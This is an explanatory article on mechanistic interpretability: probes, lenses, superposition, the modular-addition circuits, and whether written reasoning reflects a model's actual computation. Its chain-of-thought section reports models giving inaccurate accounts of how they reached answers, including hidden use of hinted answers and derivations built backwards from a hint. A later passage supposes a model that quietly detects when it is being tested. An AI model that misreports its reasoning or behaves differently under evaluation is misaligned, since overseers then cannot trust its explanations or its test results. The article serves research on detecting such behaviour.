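# Reading a Neural Network's Internal Variables: What the Methods Reach and What They Leave Unexplained

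## What an internal variable is and what it means to read one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a score for every word that might come next. To get from the text to the scores, it computes many intermediate numbers. Engineers can record all of them, but nobody designed them, since they result from training. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what these numbers stand for and what the network does with them. Much of its work concerns *internal variables*, which are quantities or concepts that the numbers encode, whether or not they appear in the text.

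Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, continues the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports finding it in the model's middle layers. When researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" there and left the rest of the numbers unchanged, the answer became "6". "The animal is a spider" is an internal variable in this sense. Swaps of this kind worked on 70 percent of fifty similar prompts.

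### From text to scores

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table called the embedding. This gives one vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the text. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020). The vector at one layer and one position is an *activation*.

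Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and without it the vector at "is" could never reflect the word "webs". The other part, a small network known as the MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it, so that after $L$ layers the vector at a given position is

$$h_L = e + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_L$$

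where $e$ is the embedding and $o_i$ is whatever layer $i$ added. This running sum is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and the layers communicate by reading from it and adding to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An observer at layer 40 may therefore find information that layer 5 wrote and that no layer after the tenth ever reads.

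The last step turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A fixed matrix, the *unembedding*, has one row per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the final vector. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "8" with row $(1, 0)$ and "6" with row $(0, 1)$, and the final vector is $(2, 1)$. The scores are then 2 and 1. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 73 percent for "8" and 27 percent for "6".

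The network has a built-in way to translate its final vector into words, because it has to output words. It has no built-in translation for the vectors in the middle of the stack, where it represents the spider.

### Directions, and more concepts than dimensions

In language models, the individual numbers in an activation mostly don't stand for one concept each. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that clean matches between a single neuron (one of the numbers in certain layers) and a single concept seem rare in large language models. There is even less reason to expect such matches in the residual stream. One could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to compensate, and every number in the stream would change while the network's behavior stayed the same.

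Researchers look for *directions* instead. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a miniature version with three neurons: record the activations while the model processes text about cats in many contexts, average them, and get something like $(0.8, 0, 0.35)$. The arrow from the origin to that point is a candidate "cat direction", and the further an activation extends along it, the more "cat" it presumably contains. If concepts with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ have directions $W_1, W_2, \dots$, then the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$

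This is the linear representation hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) finds decent support for the weak version, that some concepts are directions. The strong version, that all concepts are directions, is false for at least some models.

A space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store more concepts in an activation than the activation has dimensions, if their directions can overlap slightly. This is called *superposition*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced it by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the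 time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The pentagon also shows how concepts interfere with each other. Its five directions are 72 degrees apart. If one concept is active at strength 1, measuring along its own direction gives 1, along its two neighbours 0.31, and along the far two −0.81. The network can zero out the negative values, set a threshold somewhere above 0.31, and recover the right concept. But if two concepts that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, the reading is 0.19 along each of their directions and 0.62 along the direction of the inactive concept between them. Ranking the five directions by their readings would then put an inactive concept first. Superposition works only because such collisions are rare when concepts are rarely active.

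Superposition is less well established in real models than its popularity suggests. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what to generalize from their toy networks, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition is fundamentally correct or only useful.

### Encoding, use and computation

Someone who claims to have found "spider" inside a model could mean that the activations encode it, so that an outside procedure can recover it. They could also mean that the model uses it to produce the answer, or that they know the steps by which the model gets from "spins webs" to "spider" and from there to "8". These are separate claims, and a network with two numbers in it is enough to show the difference.

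Let the network's activation be $h = (a, b)$ and its output be $y = a$. One input produces the activation $h = (3, 7)$, so $y = 3$.

The activations encode $b$. A *probe* is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from activations. Here it can learn the weights $(0, 1)$, which give the correct value of $b$ on every input. In this example, it returns $0 \cdot 3 + 1 \cdot 7 = 7$.

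**Does the network use $b$?** No. Set $b$ to 0, or to −50, or to a million, and $y$ is still 3. Set $a$ to 5, and $y$ becomes 5. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the standard measure for this, the *indirect effect* of an intermediate quantity $z$:

$$IE = m(z = z_1) - m(\text{do}(z = z_2))$$

Here $m$ is a measurement of the output, $z_1$ is the value of $z$ in a normal run, and "do" means that the experimenter forces $z$ to the value $z_2$. With $m = y$, the indirect effect of $b$ is $3 - 3 = 0$ whatever value the experimenter forces it to. The indirect effect of forcing $a$ to 5 is $3 - 5 = -2$.

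Reading or overwriting $a$ does not show how the network computed it. Given the digits 1 and 2, one network might add them, while another might look up the sum in a table of all hundred pairs of digits. Both arrive at $a = 3$, and both output 5 when someone overwrites $a$ with 5. They also give the same answers to all hundred possible inputs, so testing their answers would not distinguish them. To tell them apart, someone has to examine or alter the steps that produce $a$.

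Real activations are messier than this pair. In the data a researcher collects, $b$ may track $a$. If the two are always equal, a probe for $a$ can learn the weights $(0, 1)$ and score perfectly while reading $b$, which doesn't affect the output. Concepts also don't line up with coordinates. The same information could be stored as $(a + b,\ a - b) = (10, -4)$, with the output computed as half the sum of the two numbers, which is again 3. Overwriting the first number would then change both $a$ and $b$. Changing $b$ alone requires adding some amount to the first number and subtracting the same amount from the second, so one has to know that direction in advance.

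Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the same distinctions and further divide the question of computation into what role each component plays and how those roles depend on each other. They use an example from neuroscience, in which a motor area in each half of a mouse's brain carries activity that predicts the movement the mouse is preparing. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity rapidly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Silencing one side alone could not have shown where the recovery came from. The difference between the two results suggests that either half can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

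### The same gap in trained networks

Useless variables like $b$ may also arise in trained networks, not just in contrived examples. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested a similar possibility. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where predicting a closing bracket requires knowing which open bracket it has to match. *Depth*, the number of brackets currently open, is natural to track, and probes could recover it from the residual stream. Yet deleting the depth directions in models trained on harder versions of the task did not reduce accuracy on long-distance pairs. Blocking the single attention link from the closing bracket to its partner reduced that accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link reduced it by 0.014.

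Depth resembles $b$ here, though not perfectly. Further interventions by Sharma and colleagues indicated that the depth and distance directions do help determine where attention should go. The experiment supports calling depth "not necessary for the answer under this deletion", but calling it "unused" goes slightly too far. The models also had only two layers.

A much larger model complicates the word "use" in a different way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish along with various tasks. "Spanish" was readable in the activations whatever the task. When the experimenters swapped it for "French", the model named French as the passage's language, and asked for a famous author in that language it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Asked to continue the passage, it carried on in fluent Spanish.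 The same readable variable behaves like $a$ in one task and like $b$ in another, so a claim that a model uses a variable is incomplete until it names the behaviour. (The model obviously still had the language available somewhere when it continued the passage. It just didn't depend on the encoding that the experimenters had changed.)

An intervention can change the output and still count against the hypothesis. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a small language model at a stage of training where it did worse than chance at choosing between names. One possible cause was a direction that encodes whether a name has already appeared, which a linear readout could find. If this direction had caused the poor performance, subtracting it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290, and to 0.230 when the experimenters subtracted four times as much. For something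 to count as a *causal variable*, changing it has to move the output in the way its meaning predicts, not just change the output.

### Which methods address which question

Probes and lenses both address encoding. A lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words; the Jacobian lens, for example, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, on average over many contexts. Methods in which a second language model describes an activation in sentences also address encoding, with a more flexible vocabulary. Testing use requires interventions, such as the interchange intervention, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Inspecting a probe's weights cannot replace an intervention, since Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found in *Decodability is Not Causality* that the features best aligned with a probe need not be the ones that drive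 the model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a large learned dictionary of features, suggest what the activations might encode, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that they break down the activations and not the mechanisms that produce them. To study computation, researchers combine methods: they split the network into parts, guess what each part does, and intervene on the connections to test the guess.

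Researchers disagree about which approach to trust. Some would judge a model only by its answers. Others would use probes and lenses to read the represented content directly. A stricter group calls something a "variable" only after an intervention supports the label. Some have the more ambitious goal of decomposing the whole network into features. Others accept partial readings, including written descriptions of activations, if they prove useful.

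## The case for judging a model by its answers, and what answers leave undecided

*Final-answer evaluation* scores a model only by whether its last answer is correct. Someone who asks a language model to solve an equation wants the right answer and never sees the activations behind it, so this score measures what people want from the model. It also uses a standard that exists independently of the model, which is rarely available for claims about what an activation represents.

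Judging a model by its answers also works on any model that accepts text. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) judged nine reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by their answers. To look at activations, they switched to four other models with public weights.

Interpretability researchers also depend on outputs. Under the indirect-effect standard, a model uses an internal variable only if changing the variable changes the output. If two networks gave the same output on every possible input, the difference between them could never help or harm a user. For example, changing the number $b$ in the two-number network of the previous section never changes the output.

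Judging a model by its answers is hard to fault if the answers cover every possible input. But evaluators see only some inputs, and a network can do well on those for more than one reason.

### Answers that fit more than one procedure

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113. They trained on about 3,830 pairs of numbers, 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs.

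The networks soon answered every training pair correctly while doing badly on the rest. Accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 percent only after some 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay that researchers call *grokking*. A test on only the 3,830 training pairs would have given a network a perfect score both before and after this rise, although it had memorised the pairs at first and could add by the end. More than $113^{8900}$ different tables of answers would earn the same score, because a table can be correct on those pairs and contain anything elsewhere. Training doesn't choose among these tables at random, and most of them are absurd, but the first one it reached still did badly on unseen pairs.

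Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the finished network adds. It places each number on a circle and adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 10 sits at 300 degrees and 3 at 90. Their sum is 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30, and 30 degrees is the position of 1. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with the standard identities

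$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

where $w$ is the angle of one step. It then scores each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is right. In the clock example, the candidate 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 positions, the answers next to the right one score 0.998, so a single circle barely separates them from it. The network therefore does the same addition on several circles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes these as circles spinning at different frequencies. The main network in the study used five. A wrong answer that is next to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on others, so the right answer has the highest total score. Performance fell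 to chance when the researchers deleted the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they deleted the other 95 percent.

Once the researchers knew the method, they could look for it at earlier stages of training. It formed gradually, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. Accuracy on those pairs rose suddenly in a later phase, as weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) removed the memorised answers. So for part of the training, even a test on unseen pairs would not have revealed a method the network had already learned.

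### Two routes to the same sums

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and reported a second method in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They named the angle-adding method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

The Pizza also begins by placing both numbers on a circle, but then it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

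$$\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer. For 10 and 3 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubled, this is 30 degrees, the position of 1. For 7 and 6, the midpoint is (−0.93, −0.25), at 195 degrees, which doubles to 390 and so also lands on 1.

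The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza uses absolute values instead, which the ordinary layers compute easily. This would explain why Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza in a network whose attention they had fixed to a constant, and the Clock in a standard transformer.

Both methods choose the right answer, but the Pizza's score for it shrinks as the midpoint approaches the centre:

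| Sum modulo 12 | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows a real failure. The numbers 1 and 7 lie opposite each other on the circle, as do 2 and 8, so both pairs have the centre as their midpoint. Their sums therefore can't be distinguished using one circle. With an odd modulus like 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a network with several circles can use the others for pairs that are nearly opposite on one.

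Zhong and colleagues used these scores to identify which method a network used. With one circle isolated in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. They also measured how a small change to each input would alter a score. The Pizza method averages the two inputs, which treats them alike, so the two effects should match. The similarity between the effects was 99 percent in the constant-attention network and 33 percent in the standard one.

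Both networks got all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums right, so their answers could not distinguish them. Other networks reached perfect accuracy in ways that nobody had worked out. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, only 34 percent met the researchers' criterion for arranging numbers in circles at all.

Researchers now dispute whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both use the same abstract algorithm. In their account, each neuron responds when the answer belongs to a certain group of candidates that lie close together on one of the circles, and the network picks the candidate that fits all the groups. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If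 a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13, it must be 10. The Clock and the Pizza would then differ only in implementation, like two programs that use the same search strategy but store their data differently.

At the end of that year, several of the same researchers went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For each network, they plotted the inputs to the neurons that share a frequency. Both plots showed the same flat disc, the shape that comes from averaging two points on a circle. The researchers conclude that the Clock, as described in 2023, is possible in theory but doesn't occur in practice. If they are right, part of Nanda and colleagues' account also needs revision.

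The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured still need an explanation. For example, when they reduced each network's number embeddings to three circles, the Clock network kept 100 percent accuracy and the Pizza network fell to 91.4 percent. This difference could matter to someone who wants to compress or edit a network. The behavioural view still works well here for someone who only wants sums, because the intact networks agree on every possible sum.

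### Asking the model how it did it

Reading what a model writes about its own work is easier than analyzing its internal variables. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as *chain of thought*. This text gives more information than the answer alone, and reading it requires no access to the weights.

A model's explanation of how it reached a correct answer can be wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that Lindsey and colleagues studied in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used an attribution graph, a map of how features inside the model influence each other and the output, to trace how the model added 36 and 59. They found that it combined a rough estimate (something near 36 plus something near 60) with features that act like entries in a lookup table. This combination can give an exact answer,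 because a sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9 always ends in 5, and the only number in the nineties that ends in 5 is 95. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

Here the model described its method after answering. Reasoning written before an answer is more plausible as evidence, because the model reads it while generating the rest and it can affect the result. But that reasoning can still omit what decided the answer. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers included an answer in the prompt as a hint. The models often adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. In one trigonometry problem with the hint "4", the model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. Its internals indicated that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate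 value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

Written reasoning can also contain a mistake that doesn't affect the answer. A model might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. The final answer is correct, but anyone who followed the written steps would get a different one.

It is harder to say how common hidden computation is. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label 15,282 written solutions from 15 open-weight models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, models trained to reason at length reached the right answer in 40.8 percent of the solutions that contained at least one labelled failure, such as an invalid inference or a skipped step. Comparable models without that training did so in 17.8 percent of theirs. In some of these solutions the model must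 have noticed its mistake and written a correction, so the figures don't measure how often computation was hidden.

Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using written reasoning for communication and monitoring. They accept that a faithful explanation can omit most of the computation, as long as it includes the factors that mattered. They also mention a warning from other researchers that counting how often a model's reasoning mentions a hint can exaggerate how unfaithful that reasoning is. But they object to treating the text as sufficient on its own. They estimate that 21.7 percent of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought rest a central claim on the assumption that it reflects what the model computes.

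### Right answers that hide bad reasoning

Sun and colleagues asked whether models can recognise bad reasoning in someone else's solution when the answer is right. They took mathematics problems with correct solutions and, without changing the final answer, removed a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a model write a circular argument. Nine models then graded the solutions, and any grade below full marks counted as spotting the flaw.

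All nine models solved at least 94.7 percent of the original problems. On the flawed solutions with valid answers, accuracy ranged from 25.2 percent for OpenAI's o1, an older model, to 83.4 percent for Claude Fable 5. When the answer was also wrong, the models caught at least 97.4 percent of the flawed solutions. In comparison, 195 people solved 80.8 percent of an easier set of problems and graded 74.5 percent of the flawed solutions correctly.

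Some of the "flaws" are debatable. In one problem, a man has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. A circular solution uses a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to conclude that he has 20 trucks, and GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. The solution is mostly nonsense, but it does show in words that 20 plus its double is 60, which is a fair check of the answer. Human graders were also close to chance at noticing deleted steps, so whether a deleted step counts as a flaw may depend partly on how much detail the grader expects.

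To find out what the models represent while grading, Sun and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish valid from invalid reasoning using activations from GPT-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The probe read the activation at the end of the solution, before the model began its assessment. The probe was about 89 percent accurate on valid solutions that the model passed and flawed ones that it rejected, but less than 50 percent accurate on flawed solutions that the model passed.

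This doesn't show that the model first recognised the flaw and then lost that information. In the probe's training examples, the reasoning was valid exactly when the model judged it valid. A probe that had only learned to predict the model's verdict would do well on such examples and badly on those where the verdict was wrong. Sun and colleagues also trained a probe on all three kinds of example, and it stayed near chance on flawed solutions that the model had judged valid. Either way, the 89 percent figure is little evidence of how well the probe works in the cases where it would be most useful.

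They then tested whether the valid answer was causing the mistakes. They raised the number in the answer by one, recorded the activations at that position, and copied them into a run on the original text. This reversed 55.6 percent of the verdicts in GPT-oss-20B and 85.6 percent in Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. Editing the number in the text reversed 69.8 and 87.3 percent, so an ordinary change to the input revealed the verdict's dependence on the answer about as well as the intervention did. The reversals don't mean that the models had started to check the steps, because a wrong answer is also a good reason to mark a solution down.

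Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make a more sweeping claim in *When Shallow Wins*, that 81.6 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's correct answers came from unstable computation. They tested the model on 500 school mathematics problems, about 6 percent of the GSM8K benchmark. It got 305 right, and they classed 56 of those answers as stable and 249 as unstable. They devised the stability measure themselves. It compares a model's activations across two runs on the same problem, and an answer is stable if the result is at least 0.65.

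The number is doubtful. Sahoo and colleagues also report that activations from separate runs have a similarity of about 0.96. Their formula would turn this into a stability of around 0.9 or more, so almost every answer would pass. The figures for a broader "fidelity" score also conflict. The score averages 0.79 for correct answers and 0.56 for incorrect ones, yet the paper gives its correlation with correctness as −0.21. That correlation must be positive when correct answers have the higher average, so these figures can't all describe the same data. The paper also reports exactly seven "reasoning hops" in models of two different sizes, because it defines hops as the quarter of layers with the largest changes, which is always seven in a 28-layer model. A defender of the behavioural view could fairly say that the 61 percent accuracy figure is the paper's most reliable result.

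### Wrong answers that hide usable information

Answers can also make a model look less capable than it is. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) gave models logic puzzles whose correct answers were split equally among "true", "false" and "unknown". They counted the option to which a model assigned the highest probability as its answer, rather than letting it write freely.

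On puzzles with unfamiliar vocabulary, Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" 999 times out of 1,000, and its accuracy was 0.333, which is chance. But a probe on its activations recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.830, and 0.972 on puzzles like those it had trained on. Probes trained on random labels stayed at chance.

By itself, this shows that the answer is decodable. The next step is more informative. Yan and colleagues added one fixed number to the score of every "true" and another to the score of every "false", choosing the numbers so that the three answers would come up equally often. For one puzzle whose answer was "true", the scores changed as follows:

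| | "true" | "false" | "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | −5.89 | −6.18 | −3.49 |
| Amount added | 3.25 | 1.55 | 0 |
| After the correction | −2.64 | −4.63 | −3.49 |

Accuracy rose from 0.333 to 0.602. On ProofWriter, a set of puzzles in more natural language, it rose from 0.334 to 0.678, and 25 unlabelled examples were enough to get nearly all of the gain. The original scores must have contained information about individual puzzles that a general preference for "unknown" had masked. Applying the same two numbers to every puzzle can't teach a model logic, and balancing the answers can't by itself explain the gain, because assigning the three labels at random in equal numbers would still give an accuracy of about one third.

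Yan and colleagues describe this as intact logic hidden by the output, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Corrected accuracy is still well below the probe's, and they acknowledge that their controls can't exclude every shortcut. The correction also assumes that the evaluator knows how often each answer should occur, and it had no reliable effect on two models from the Pythia family. The experiment does establish that a score at chance can come from a biased choice among answers as well as from missing information.

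### Would better tests be enough?

Most of these failures come from weak tests, and better tests would catch many of them without looking at the model's activations. Testing on unseen pairs showed that the network had memorised its sums. Sun and colleagues' flawed solutions are a behavioural test, and the correction by Yan and colleagues needs only a model's output scores. Planting a hint in the prompt can show that a model's written reasoning leaves out what drove the answer.

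However, changing the inputs only tests for alternatives that someone has thought of. Asking the same question repeatedly, or in different words, catches a model whose answers vary, but not one with a shortcut that gives the same wrong answer every time. Testing a model on unfamiliar data can show that it fails there, but not why. In Qwen3.5-2B, another model that Yan and colleagues tested, probe accuracy dropped from 0.918 to 0.661 when the vocabulary changed, while the accuracy of the model's chosen answers stayed at 0.333. If a model detects a test without mentioning it, its behaviour in the test may not predict its behaviour elsewhere.

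Even a revealing mistake can fit more than one procedure. If a model adds 36 and 59 and gets 85, it may have failed to carry the one, or it may have combined the right last digit with a rough estimate that was ten too low. An answer of 105 would be better evidence of the second procedure, but a tester would have to wait for the model to produce it. Barez and colleagues say that hidden shortcuts of this sort can be detected only with access to the model's internals, since the written steps can be coherent and the answer correct. That may be slightly too strong, because a large enough collection of mistakes could favour one procedure over another, though a model that rarely makes mistakes won't provide one.

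Knowing the procedure also helps a tester find failures. The Pizza formula implies that sums of nearly opposite numbers should be the weakest. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with a single circle, its accuracy did fall to zero at particular differences between the two inputs. Someone without the formula could have found those failures by trying all 3,481 sums, but a language model has far too many possible inputs to try them all.

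## The case for reading represented content directly: probes and lenses

Anyone who has a language model's weights can record its activations on the inputs they care about, though nobody can try every input. Many researchers believe these recordings let them read much of what the model represents, including things that never appear in its answers.

One of them is Neel Nanda, the first author of the modular-addition study in the previous section, who now leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited, he gives a reason to expect readable variables. A model that computes (3 + 4) × 2 without writing out any steps has to store the 7 between the addition and the multiplication. Later layers receive the results of earlier ones only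 through the residual stream, so the 7 must be there. If many parts of the network produce or use the same concept, sharing one direction for it is also efficient, much as programmers agree on a format for data that several programs need.

In rough outline, factual recall begins before the model has read the whole prompt. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model retrieves "basketball" while it processes the word "Jordan", before it reaches "sport". It also retrieves facts like "Chicago" at that point, since the rest of the sentence could still require either.

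This argument makes readable variables likely, but it doesn't reveal which direction stands for which concept. Probes and lenses are ways of finding out.

### Probes

A *linear probe* multiplies each number in an activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

To build a probe for "the animal is a spider", a researcher collects prompts that do and don't imply a spider, labels them 1 and 0, and records each prompt's activation at a chosen layer and position. Training starts from arbitrary weights and updates them after each example by adding (label − $p$) × $h$ to $w$ and (label − $p$) to $b$, usually scaled down to keep the steps small.

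Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and all weights start at 0, so that $p$ is 50 percent for every prompt. A spider prompt gives the activation (2, 1). The error is 0.5, so $w$ becomes (1, 0.5) and $b$ becomes 0.5. The next prompt is about something else and gives the activation (0, 2). The probe assigns it an 82 percent chance of being about a spider. The error is −0.82, so $w$ becomes (1, −1.14) and $b$ becomes −0.32. After these two steps, the probe assigns 63 percent to the spider prompt and 7 percent to the other. In real training, researchers repeat this over many examples, then test the probe on examples it was not trained on.

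Averaging activations is a quicker way to build a probe and needs no training loop. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for unspoken concepts this way. For each concept, they took the mean activation over prompts that imply it through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the mean over all the concepts. Because the clues and questions vary, their effects should mostly average out, leaving what the prompts share.

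Probes take little compute to train, and they can target properties that have no convenient name, as long as someone can label a dataset of examples. But each probe is trained to detect only the property its maker chose, and it can pick up something that merely accompanies that property. Researchers run controls to check for this, which a later section covers. Someone who doesn't know what to look for needs a method that comes with its own list of candidates.

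### The logit lens

Every language model already has a list of candidates, which is its vocabulary. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist proposed applying the model's last step to the vectors in the middle of the stack. This is the *logit lens*:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies to its final vector before scoring words. The result ranks the whole vocabulary, roughly by how likely the model would be to output each word if it stopped at that layer. The method needs no labels or training.

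The logit lens assumes that a concept lies along the same direction in the middle of the network as at the end. In the earlier two-word vocabulary, "8" has the row (1, 0) and "6" has the row (0, 1). Suppose an early layer stores "8" as (0, 2) and later layers swap the two numbers, so the final vector is (2, 0) and the model answers "8". The logit lens would rank "6" first when applied to the early layer's vector.

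Something similar happens in real models. The logit lens works well in late layers and gets worse further back. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier work which found that it is biased towards certain tokens and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on identifying Mars. In the upper layers it found "Mars" and then "red". Below layer 58, it produced fragments like "vah" and "valea". (They number layers by percentage of depth, so layer 58 is a bit past the middle.)

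The logit lens works even in the middle of a network, which is a little surprising. Nanda suggests that training has to put shared directions somewhere, and that a slight pull towards the output direction for the same word, repeated across many prompts, could be enough to determine where.

### The tuned lens

If the coordinates change between layers, one could learn a translation. The *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts a fitted map in front of the model's last step:

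$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$, trained so that the words predicted from that layer match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

The tuned lens succeeds by that standard. Gurnee and colleagues found that it predicted the model's output better than the other lenses at every depth. However, its training does not reward finding "Mars" in a computation that ends in "red". On the Mars prompt, its top word was "red" from layer 38 onwards, and "Mars" appeared only further down the list in some layers. On prompts where the next token was a period or a line break, it recovered almost none of the intermediate concepts.

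In the early layers, the tuned lens barely used the activation. Its fitted matrix did almost nothing there, and removing its offset, which is the same for every input, made its readings nearly identical to the logit lens's. It predicted better than the logit lens in those layers because the offset supplied a fixed estimate of which words are common.

### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, also applies a matrix before the last step. They calculate this matrix from how the model responds to small changes, rather than fitting it to the model's predictions.

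Take the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and change it by a small amount $\delta$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at position $t$ and, through attention, at every later position $t'$. For a small enough $\delta$, the final vector changes by about

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is the *Jacobian*, a table of slopes. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how fast the $i$th number in the final vector changes as the $j$th number in the activation changes. In the example where later layers exchange two numbers, the Jacobian is

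$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying the early activation (0, 2) by it gives (2, 0), which the unembedding correctly turns into "8".

In a real model the slopes depend on the prompt and the position. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average them over source positions, over all positions from there on, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, which resemble the text that models learn from:

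$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\ t,\ t' \geq t}{\text{average}}\ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The last step is the same as before:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

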